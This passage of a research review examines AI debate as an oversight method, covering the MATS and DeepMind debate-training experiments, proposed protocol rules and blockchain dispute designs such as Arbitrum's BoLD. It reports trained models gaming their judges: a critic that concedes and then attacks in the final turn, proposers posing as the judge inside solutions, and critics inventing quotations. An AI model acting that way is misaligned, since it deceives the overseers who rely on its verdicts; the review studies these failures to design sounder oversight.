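But a valid argument can still have a false premise. If the dishonest debater adds "if these three things are true, the water level falls" to the iceberg argument, the solver will accept it. The dishonest debater has at least had to state the doubtful step, so the honest debater can dispute it, but somebody still has to judge whether it is true.

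Strict checks can also reject good arguments. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) points out that a sentence containing an unexplained pronoun may not entail a statement that is correct in context. Short debate arguments rely heavily on context, so a checker would also need to see the earlier rounds.

### Filters and training

Even a fairly accurate checker would accept many insufficient splits if most splits are insufficient. Suppose 27% of a model's splits are sufficient, as in the sample from Weir and colleagues, and a checker judges both sufficient and insufficient splits correctly 90% of the time. About 23% of the splits it accepts will still be insufficient. If every split in a debate must pass the same checker, an honest debater who makes five sufficient splits has only a 59% chance of getting all five accepted, assuming the checker's errors are independent.

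Fixed claim types would make some of these errors easier to catch. For instance, software can confirm that a quotation appears in the passage. But a genuine quotation may be irrelevant to the answer, and a step labelled "entails" may still be invalid. The format is most useful if it requires a debater to state how the quotation supports the answer, so that the opponent can challenge that connection.

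The evidence for training on screened examples is better. Weir and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings of 24,000 decompositions in each subject to train a much smaller model. Its score on science questions rose from 45 to 66, higher than GPT-4's score of 59. Ryu and colleagues found that training a model on arguments they had reconstructed improved its performance on seven critical thinking tasks.

The models in both studies had no incentive to produce an argument that only looked well supported. A dishonest prover would have that incentive if its reward depended on passing an automatic check, and training could teach it to find unsupported arguments that the check misses. It would be safer to treat a failed check as a reason to debate whether the parts support the claim, and to let the opponent raise that question even when the check passes.

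## Holding back the real objection until the last turn

In a debate with a fixed number of turns, nobody can answer the final turn. The debater who speaks last can gain by saving an objection for it, so that the opponent spends its turns on other things. In July 2026, a team at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reported that a language model had learned a version of this tactic in training, although its instructions included a note about seeking the truth.

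### Training a proposer and a critic

The team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters, to play both sides in debates about competition mathematics. The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a public dataset. The longer of the two debate formats ran as follows.

1. The proposer presents a solution.
2. The critic comments on it.
3. The proposer replies.
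4. The critic makes a final statement.
5. The judge decides whether to accept the solution.

The shorter format skipped steps 3 and 4, so the critic spoke last in both formats. The judge was a separate model that didn't change during training. In some runs it was Llama 3.1 8B, which is much weaker than the debaters, and in others it was the original Qwen model. The critic gained whenever the proposer lost.

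The team compared these formats with two kinds of training that had no critic. In the first, called consultancy, the proposer tried to convince the judge, and the team expected this to work worst. In the second kind, the proposer earned its reward by matching the true answer, which they expected to work best. Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 questions, and a run of 100 steps cost about $250.

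Solutions to new questions became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, both debate formats ended up between the two comparison runs in accuracy, as the team had hoped. With the stronger judge, the results were too close to rank. That judge could tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly before training, so a critic could do little to help.

### Baseless criticism and late reversals

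After about 50 steps of the longer format, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened to the stronger judge, but more slowly and less severely.

The critic used two tactics in the transcripts. In the first, it condemned every solution in harsh language, repeating that the solution was incomplete and inadequate as a proof. In the second, which the team called a back-stab, it began by saying that the solution appeared correct. The proposer then used its only reply when it had nothing to rebut, and the critic declared the solution incorrect in the final turn. The attack it held back was often baseless, but the same timing would also keep the proposer from answering a sound objection.

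The team blamed two features of the format. The critic earned a reward only for getting solutions rejected, so it had no incentive to admit that one was correct. It also always spoke last. Changing the order of speeches would fix only the second problem.

The proposer kept improving while the judge got worse because the training method compares each solution with the average of the eight solutions to the same question. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. It wrongly rejects most correct solutions, but they still earn more on average than wrong ones, so training still favours them. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, all eight solutions would earn the same and the proposer would learn nothing. A worsening judge is therefore a warning sign even while the solutions are improving.

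The published curves come from a single random seed. The team wrote that its other runs were consistent with them. It also wrote that it had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. Repeating four configurations three times would cost about $3,000, so other researchers could check the result fairly cheaply.

The critic in this format also never picks a subclaim for a further round, and the judge decides on the whole solution. The experiment is therefore evidence about timing and about holding debaters to what they said earlier, but not about splitting.

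### A better result at Google DeepMind

A month later, Brown-Cohen and Kenton reported that debate training had made a judge harder to fool. Their debaters started from a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students.

Without a critic, the proposer soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting remarks in which it posed as the judge or as an opponent who could find no flaws. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solutions stayed near their peak accuracy instead of getting worse.

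| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The improvement in peak accuracy is small. The steadiness is probably more useful, because on tasks without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training at the right moment.

The DeepMind critic also had the last word, so speaking last doesn't always let a critic mislead the judge. But it had only one turn, with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, while the MATS critic had two turns of up to 768 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Brown-Cohen and Kenton emphasise another difference. They think the MATS debaters had nearly mastered their questions before training, which led the team to restrict the debaters' reasoning artificially. Too much differed between the experiments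 to say which factor mattered most. The word limit is a strong candidate, because the DeepMind critic also fooled its judge in early runs without one.

The limit didn't make the critic honest. The critic was usually instructed to confirm correct solutions, and it often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. It learned to point out skipped steps and quibble about wording, such as whether the numbers in a problem should be real or complex. A critic instructed to make the strongest case against the solution learned the same behaviour.

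The DeepMind team also tried giving the proposer the last word. They weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic responded by bluffing, often inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. When the proposer could reply, the judge's verdicts improved, and solutions were nearly as accurate as those from debate training with the normal judge. The replies were not especially honest either, since the proposer began to use capital letters and make accusations of its own. Early tests with the normal judge found no benefit from a reply.

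### Whether extra turns help

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the value of extra turns without training a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. This produced more than 52,000 responses per question and cost about $500 each time. A weaker model scored the exchanges. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if each side submitted the most persuasive of, for example, ten attempts, which is a rough substitute for training the debaters to win.

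The experiments used 28 questions, divided among programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a reply from the proposer raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles, but lowered it on the proofs.

Choosing the most persuasive critique made no measurable difference compared with using an ordinary one. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its samples were too noisy to detect a small benefit and that stronger selection might reveal one. Other results suggest that training the critic matters. *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2026) found that critics trained alongside a text generator worked better than fixed ones. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, training against a fixed critic did no better than training with no critic.

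The study couldn't have found a back-stab, because its prompts forbade the critic to concede and any third turn went to the proposer. Picking the best of ten attempts also selects only from what an untrained model already does, while training can gradually produce behaviour that the original model would almost never show.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics to their earlier tests on programming and logic. Before the speeches begin, their critic decides whether it agrees with the proposer, and it can't change sides afterward. Both debaters then write their rebuttals at the same time. The table compares the judge's accuracy in these debates with its accuracy when only the proposer speaks.

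| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +10.9 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +1.5 (not significant) |
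| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.3 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +0.6 (not significant) |

In the earlier tests, the critic helped mainly by getting judges to reject wrong answers. In the three pairings that benefited, the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected correct ones barely changed. After training, however, the MATS critic persuaded the judge to reject correct solutions. Neither debater in the tests by Elasky and colleagues had been trained to win, so neither had much reason to save an attack for later. Their finding that rebuttals make no difference therefore doesn't show that late turns are harmless once training starts.

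A commenter on the 2026 update made the related objection that if the critic is free to agree, the setup is a grader with extra help and not really adversarial debate. The researchers accepted that description and said they wanted to train models in both kinds of debate.

Their results also suggest why a baseless attack can work. For the Qwen3.5-35B judge, recall, the share of relevant cases a judge identifies, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong about harder questions, which explains part of the gap, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly accepting the critic's view without scrutiny.

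### How policy debate handles the last speech

Human debating competitions have dealt with late objections for decades. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 post by a former high school debater who saw the MATS team's work, recommends borrowing from American policy debate. There, a team of two (the affirmative) argues for a proposal and another team of two (the negative) argues against it.

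Each debater first gives an eight-minute constructive speech, followed by three minutes of cross-examination, in which an opponent questions the debater live rather than questioning a saved copy. Each debater later gives a five-minute rebuttal. Debaters can introduce new arguments only in the constructive speeches, and judges know to ignore any in the final speech. The speaking order changes for the rebuttals so that the affirmative, which has to prove its case, speaks first and last in the debate.

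Because the order changes, the negative gives its second constructive speech and first rebuttal back to back. The affirmative then has five minutes to answer thirteen minutes of argument. Many debaters speak at about 300 words a minute to fit in as much as possible. At that speed, the negative can deliver 3,900 words, and the affirmative has time for only 1,500 in reply.

Policy debate judges commonly treat an argument as conceded if the other side doesn't answer it. This is reasonable, because a judge who supplied the missing answers would be taking part in the debate. But the convention also makes a weak argument worth making whenever it takes longer to answer than to state. If a team makes 20 short arguments and its opponents have time to answer only 15, the other five count in the team's favour, even if each would have failed as soon as someone replied.

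Without the ban on new arguments in rebuttals, this convention would let the last speaker win nearly every time. Nobody can answer the last speech, so everything new in it would count as conceded.

AI judges can reward quantity without any such convention, as the DeepMind judge did before the critic had a word limit. Word limits help, but the former debater asks whether models with a token limit would start to argue in compressed, inhuman language, the machine version of fast speech. Zooming is a better defence against quantity, since a debater gains little from 19 arguments that the judge never has to decide.

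### Trying the rules against the back-stab

The MATS team suggested penalising baseless criticism and having both sides make their final statements simultaneously. In the comments on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, Ethan Elasky, who has also debated competitively, proposed using recursion payments and banning late arguments. Nobody has reported retraining the MATS debaters under any of these rules, but we can reason about what each would do.

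Elasky's version requires both sides to set out their full case at the start. After that, an argument is allowed only if it responds directly to something new. A critic who had said the solution appeared correct could not then attack it in the last turn. Judges should find this fairly easy to enforce, since they only have to compare two short statements by the same debater.

A cleverer critic could make a vague objection in its first turn, perhaps that the middle of the proof needs more support, and reveal the details in its last. It could also claim that its attack was a response to the proposer's reply. The judge would then have to decide whether an argument was really new, which is much harder than noticing a reversal. The ban also doesn't prevent criticism that is baseless from the start, and it stops an honest critic from reporting an error it finds late.

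Debaters usually can't set out their full case at the start of a recursive debate, so Elasky suggests requiring each new argument to address the claim currently in dispute. This rule would at least prevent a debater from returning to a claim it had already accepted.

A rule requiring simultaneous final statements prevents a debater from adapting its last statement to the opponent's. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes an earlier experiment with a similar structure. The debaters wrote their openings without seeing each other's, and then each wrote one more speech after reading both openings.

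However, the back-stab can still work when the critic can't see the proposer's last statement. The critic can say at first that the solution appears correct, then raise its real objection in its final statement. The proposer, writing at the same time, has no objection to answer. Elasky also points out that both sides might save their arguments for the end. The rule is fairer than letting the critic go last, but on its own it would probably do little against this tactic.

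Suppose the critic gains 1 point if the judge rejects the solution, loses k points if the judge finds the criticism baseless, and gets nothing for conceding. An attack with probability p of succeeding is then worth making when p is greater than k/(1 + k). If k is 1, the critic should attack whenever it has a better than even chance of succeeding.

If harsh language fools the judge 80% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 4 points to discourage it, but that would also deter an honest critic whose sound objections succeed 70% of the time. The rule works only if the judge is more likely to accept a sound objection than a baseless one, and in the MATS experiment the weak judge no longer was.

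When training on problems with known answers, such as mathematics, developers could use those answers to decide on penalties. Brown-Cohen and Kenton tried something close to this by rewarding a critic when the judge reached the correct verdict, but the critic made slow progress. When they instead rewarded it for classifying solutions itself, it learned to tell correct ones from wrong ones reasonably well. So the critic's trouble was in getting the judge to accept the right verdict.

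Another way to make criticism riskier is to require the critic to defend an answer of its own. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a 2026 follow-up to the pixel experiment with handwritten digits, compares several versions of this rule. One program names a digit, a second opposes it, and the judge sees only the four of the image's 36 squares that the two programs reveal. The figures below give the share of images for which the first program named the true digit when the judge saw only the squares and had learned from debates under the same rule.

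| What the critic has to do | One turn each | Two turns each |
|---|---|---|
| Only attack the first answer | 92.6% | 86.8% |
| Name its own answer before any squares appear | 93.8% | 88.6% |
| Name its own answer after all the squares appear | 88.1% | 84.6% |

Early commitment did slightly better than free criticism, and late commitment did worse. But under early commitment, if both programs name the same digit, neither gains anything from showing the judge useful squares, and the judge itself identified only about 58% of the digits under that rule. Late commitment is meant to avoid this problem. Committing to an answer would also be difficult for a critic of a mathematical proof, because it may find a real error without knowing the right answer.

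Recursion payments would let a proposer buy another turn after a late attack. This is the only one of the four rules that directly restores the reply that such an attack otherwise prevents. It also leaves honest critics free to raise an error whenever they find it.

Suppose a win is worth 1 point and the proposer can give up 0.05 points for a reply. If the reply rescues a correct solution 30% of the time, using it gains the proposer 0.25 points on average, but if it rescues a wrong solution only 4% of the time, using it loses 0.01 points. The deduction then favours correct solutions, provided that the judge can tell a good reply from a bad one. The DeepMind results with a weakened judge are encouraging on this point, although the reply there carried no deduction. A critic could also give up points for another turn and attack again, so the proposer may have to give up points for more than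 one reply.

Combining the ban on reversals with payments looks more promising than any single rule. The ban adds little overhead and would stop the exact behaviour that the MATS critic learned, while payments would give the proposer a chance to answer attacks that get around the ban. Neither rule would give the critic a reason to be honest about a correct solution.

### A model or a warning

Former debaters disagree about how much AI researchers should borrow from competitive debate. The post's author, who debated for three years in high school, thinks policy debate is useful because it is a game that people have tried to exploit for decades. Its organisers have already found rules against some of the behaviour that AI debaters are now learning. The author admits that the plans debaters propose are often ridiculous and doesn't want AI verdicts to resemble the results of a policy round.

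David Africa, who won a major international tournament in other formats and later judged its final, replied that human debating shows more about how AI debate could fail than about what it could achieve. Debaters speak very quickly and misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward them for it. He had seen something similar in experiments with AI debaters. Special roles and extra rules could also make it harder to train a model against copies of itself and to prove anything about the result.

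Elasky made a similar case from experience with Lincoln–Douglas debate, another American format. The formats under the most competitive pressure have become games in which the speech times are fixed but debaters often don't discuss the announced topic at all. Elasky also thought human debaters easily misunderstand what recursive debate is for, because they are used to presenting their whole argument in a few speeches.

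The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Elasky's own proposal for free-text debates includes a version of the rule against late arguments. That rule seems worth borrowing because it addresses a weakness both kinds of debate share. The rest of the format is less attractive, particularly the convention about unanswered arguments, which would reward a model for producing more objections than its opponent has room to answer.

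In reply to Africa, the post's author suggested testing a protocol based on policy debate alongside a simpler one. The MATS setup would suit such a test. Researchers could train the same models with and without the rule, then count how often the critic reverses its position and how often the judge rejects a correct solution. If reversals disappeared but the judge still rejected correct solutions just as often, the critic would have found another way to win.

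## Delay attacks in blockchain computation disputes

Some blockchain networks already settle disputes about money with a procedure very close to recursive debate. The debaters have run the same program but report different results, and the judge is another program that can check only one step of the computation. An attacker who can't win a dispute may still want to drag it out, so the designers of these networks have had to plan in detail for stalling.

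A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together, each repeating every computation on it. This makes the record hard to falsify but makes computing slow and expensive. Networks such as Offchain Labs' Arbitrum therefore run programs elsewhere and post only the results to Ethereum, a larger blockchain. Ethereum accepts a result unless somebody disputes it within about a week. If Ethereum accepted a false result, an attacker might be able to withdraw all the money held on the network. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) puts that amount at about $10 billion for Arbitrum.

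### Refereed delegation

The procedure is older than its use on blockchains. In refereed delegation of computation, a weak computer delegates a program to several powerful ones, on the assumption that at least one is honest. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea to Feige and colleagues in the late 1980s. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum later developed protocols that work for any computation, and these are simpler and much more efficient than those that rely on a single untrusted computer.

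*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) credits Canetti and colleagues with the version that blockchains now use. With two parties, it works as follows.

1. The parties agree on the program and its starting state. Each posts a hash, a short fingerprint, of the final state it calculated.
2. If the hashes differ, one party posts a hash of the state halfway through.
3. The other party picks the half that it disputes.
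4. They repeat this until a single step is left, and the referee checks it.

A dispute on Arbitrum can cover 2<sup>55</sup> steps (about 36 quadrillion), but 55 halvings are enough to isolate one. An honest party always wins because it has run the program and knows the correct state at every point, so it can tell which half contains the error. A dishonest party therefore can't use an obfuscated argument.

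### Running down the clock

The simplest way to stall is not to move. A deadline for each move deals with deliberate silence, but an honest party may also miss a deadline through no fault of its own, because attackers can sometimes keep other people's transactions off a blockchain for a while. Designers call this censorship and assume that an attacker can sustain it for about a week in total. According to Arbitrum's documentation, that is the longest an attacker could censor Ethereum before people intervened.

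If every move had a deadline of more than a week, a dispute with 55 halvings could last over a year. Arbitrum's original protocol instead gave each side a single time allowance for the whole dispute, much like a chess clock. This allowance, called the challenge period, included a week for possible censorship and several hours for the moves themselves. A side that used up its allowance lost, so a dispute between two parties could take at most two challenge periods.

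Optimism, a rival network, gives each side a 3.5-day clock. According to its technical specification *Fault Dispute Game*, a side whose clock has nearly run out receives a fixed amount of extra time. This should help against an opponent who saves a move for the last moment.

### Opening many false disputes

A clock limits the length of each dispute but not the number of disputes. Canetti and colleagues suggested handling many parties by running the disputes either one after another or all at once. In the first case, an attacker with enough false identities can delay the result indefinitely. In the second, an honest party may need unlimited resources to keep up.

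Arbitrum's original protocol let disputes run at the same time but allowed each party only one at a time. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) explains how attackers could exploit this. Suppose ten attackers put up deposits. One posts a false result, while the other nine post the correct one. The nine then take turns disputing the false result and lose on purpose, as slowly as possible, before any honest party gets a turn. With ten deposits, the attackers would cause a delay of about 20 challenge periods, or more than four months.

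The attack assumes that attackers can control the order in which Ethereum processes moves. Because of this danger, Offchain Labs let only a small group of well-known parties take part in disputes. It then designed BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay), which went live on 12 February 2025 and lets anyone take part.

### Committing to every state

In BoLD, a party has to commit to every state of the computation, not just the last one. Suppose a program starts with 1 and doubles it four times, giving 2, 4, 8 and 16. Under the old protocol, a party claimed only that the final state was 16. An attacker could make this correct claim, then lose the dispute on purpose by saying that the state halfway through was 5 instead of 4.

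Under BoLD, the party hashes all four states, hashes the results in pairs, and posts the final hash. To split the claim, it publishes one hash for the states 2 and 4 and another for 8 and 16. The program on Ethereum checks that these two hashes combine into the original. The attacker can't replace the 4 with a 5, because finding different states that produce the same hash is practically impossible.

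Suppose another party claims the states are 2, 4, 9 and 18. The two claims differ only in their second halves. One more split isolates the third state, and the referee confirms that doubling 4 gives 8.

Anyone who splits a correct claim this way produces correct parts, so an attacker can no longer sabotage the correct result by pretending to defend it. Honest parties need only one deposit between them for that result, and each can take over from another without having to trust that party.

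### A timer for every claim

BoLD lets all the claims compete at once. It gives a timer to each claim rather than to each party, and the timer runs as long as no rival claim contradicts that claim. A claim's total is the time on its own timer plus the smaller of the totals for its two halves, because the claim is correct only if both halves are. The first result whose total reaches a set threshold wins.

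For example, the correct result might stand unopposed for a day before a false one appears and stops its timer. An honest party then splits the correct result. If the attacker does nothing, neither half has a rival, so their timers run and the total keeps growing. The attacker therefore can't gain by staying silent. If the attacker splits the false result too, the honest party splits whichever half now has a rival.

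Alvarez and colleagues prove that this limits the delay. At any moment, either the correct result is gaining time, or the dispute is moving one split closer to a single step, or an honest move is waiting for Ethereum to process it, or the attacker is using up some of its week of censorship. Apart from the first, these can last only a limited time. For a computation of 2<sup>k</sup> steps, the total is at most

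C + (δ + 1)(k + 2),

where C is the maximum censorship and δ is the normal delay for one move, both measured in Ethereum blocks. If the threshold is slightly higher than this, the correct result wins within about twice the threshold. The proof also shows that the correct result and a false rival can't both gain time from the same dispute at the same moment, which keeps the false one below the threshold.

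The formula doesn't include the number of false claims, so a thousand cause no more delay than one. Arbitrum's *A gentle introduction* puts the current challenge period at about 6.4 days and the maximum total time at twice that, just under 13 days. Censoring an honest party throughout would also be difficult. Ethereum produces about 50,000 blocks a week, and *Economic Censorship Games* estimates that an honest party needs to include at most about 60 transactions in them.

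### Deposits and running out of money

The Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD* notes that the correct result wins only if at least one honest party still has the resources to defend it. An attacker who can't delay the verdict for long might instead open so many disputes that honest parties run out of money.

Deposits make delay attacks expensive. Arbitrum's *Frequently asked questions about BoLD (FAQ)* explains that if claims were free, anyone could post false ones to delay withdrawals by 14 days instead of 7. Its example of a large enough deposit is 200 WETH, a token that represents ether, Ethereum's currency. Losers forfeit their deposits, which can reimburse honest parties for their costs.

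In the version described so far, the designers can make an attack as expensive as they like by raising the deposit. Each false claim forces honest parties to pay for a limited number of moves, so a deposit of roughly ten times that cost makes the attacker spend about ten times as much as the honest parties.

But hashing 2<sup>55</sup> states would take too long in practice, so BoLD works in three stages. The parties first find the block of transactions they disagree about, then a large group of steps within it, and finally a single instruction. Each stage requires new deposits, which honest parties may have to match. To make attackers spend ten times as much as honest parties at every stage, the designers must set the first deposit to at least 1,000 times a certain transaction cost. If they accept equal spending, the first deposit they need is at most three times that cost.

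Felten and Jordan (2023) announced the protocol in *BOLD, Permissionless Validation for Arbitrum Chains* and said it would keep dishonest parties from raising honest parties' costs. The three-stage version achieves this only partly, because attackers can still force honest parties to spend in proportion to the attackers' own spending, although the honest parties get their money back afterwards.

Alvarez and colleagues also describe deposits that increase with the number of rival claims, so that the second claim requires twice the basic deposit, the third three times, and so on. A hundred false claims would then require a total of 5,050 basic deposits, while an honest party who posted last would need 101. They think this could work well with one or two stages, but probably not with three.

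Refunds are harder to work out than the verdict. In a later stage, an attacker can support a correct claim with a false history, and this support may carry the claim over the threshold. Alvarez and colleagues describe this as choosing the "right winner" for the "wrong reason". The program on Ethereum can't determine which of the later deposits were honest, so someone has to run the original computation to find out.

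### A slower and cheaper design

Cartesi, a rival of Arbitrum, balances delay and cost differently. Its protocol in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) pairs claims off in a knockout tournament. An honest party faces only one opponent at a time, and doubling the number of false claims adds only one round. The honest party's costs grow with the logarithm of the number of false claims, whereas in BoLD they grow in proportion to that number.

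The drawback is delay. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that eight false claims could hold up a single-stage tournament for five weeks, compared with two weeks for BoLD. A two-stage tournament could take 16 weeks.

Dave, Cartesi's later design, avoids the extra stages by using a cryptographic proof to check a much larger final step. Claims compete in groups of up to four, in rounds of 18 hours. A claim is eliminated only after failing to win its group 21 times, because censorship might have caused a failure. Making an honest claim run out of time uses up at least 8 hours of the attacker's censorship, and a week contains only 21 periods of that length.

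Nehab and colleagues compare what honest parties would need to withstand an attacker willing to lose 3 million ether.

| Protocol | Deposit (ether) | Other costs (ether) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks |
| Cartesi's earlier tournament, one stage | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks |
| BoLD, one stage | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week |
| BoLD, three stages | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week |

These delays assume no censorship. With a full week of censorship, Dave would take about seven weeks and BoLD about two. One of the competing teams calculated all these figures rather than measuring them in real attacks. Both teams agree that BoLD limits the delay but needs well-funded defenders, while Dave takes longer but is affordable for almost anyone. Dave seems safer where rich attackers are likely, because a long delay is an inconvenience, whereas defenders who run out of money could let a false result win.

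### Which defences would work in AI debate

Neither team discusses AI debate, so the comparison that follows is an inference from how their rules work.

A clock only has to count time or moves, so AI debates could use one directly. It could also be stricter than on a blockchain, because the organisers control the connection and know that a silent debater isn't being censored. But a debater can waste rounds while replying quickly. Limiting how often each side may choose which part of the argument to examine next would stop endless loops, though a single return to the original question could still leave the honest debater with too few choices to start again.

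BoLD avoids this problem because every split stays on record and repeating a move changes nothing. Debate organisers could keep a similar record and resume from the last split whenever a debater returned to an old question. They would still have to recognise the question if the debater reworded it, whereas Ethereum only has to compare two hashes.

Deposits and forfeits need only a count of moves and a verdict. Recursion payments are already similar, especially if the winner gets them back. BoLD's rising deposits suggest that each further choice of where to zoom could also require a larger deposit than the last. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) describes a way to fund disputes without a large starting budget, by using the rewards from one round to pay for the next. If the number of disputes doubles each round, ten rounds are enough to deal with 1,023 opponents.

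Deposits might deter a dishonest debater more reliably than a blockchain attacker. The debater can gain only points, so the organisers can set the penalty for stalling higher than anything it could win, whereas a successful attack on Arbitrum could be worth billions. But an honest debater must also be able to risk the penalty, and it can't be as sure of winning as a party that has run the program.

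A problem like the reimbursement one could also arise in training. A correct verdict doesn't show that every argument for the winning answer was sound, so developers who reward all of those arguments equally may teach a model to defend true claims with false arguments.

Exact commitment is much harder to transfer to AI debate. It works for Cartesi because its machine starts from a fully specified state and receives no randomness from outside, so two honest runs produce the same states and hash. Two honest physicists explaining the iceberg would write different arguments, and one might make a mistake the other doesn't. A correct answer can therefore lose because its defender argued badly, which BoLD prevents. A hash also fixes only an argument's wording, like the checksums that Chen and colleagues use, so debaters would still need cross-examination to fix its meaning.

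Guaranteed halving has the same limitation. Ethereum can make slow splitting impossible by rejecting any split that isn't in the middle, but claims in English have no steps to count, so there is no midpoint to check.

The full set of defences could work in debates about code, where both sides can run the same program and compare every state. But many useful questions mix computation with human judgment, as in the caffeine review that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe. In that review, an exact record could show whether a debater added up the results correctly, but not whether a study was flawed enough to leave out.
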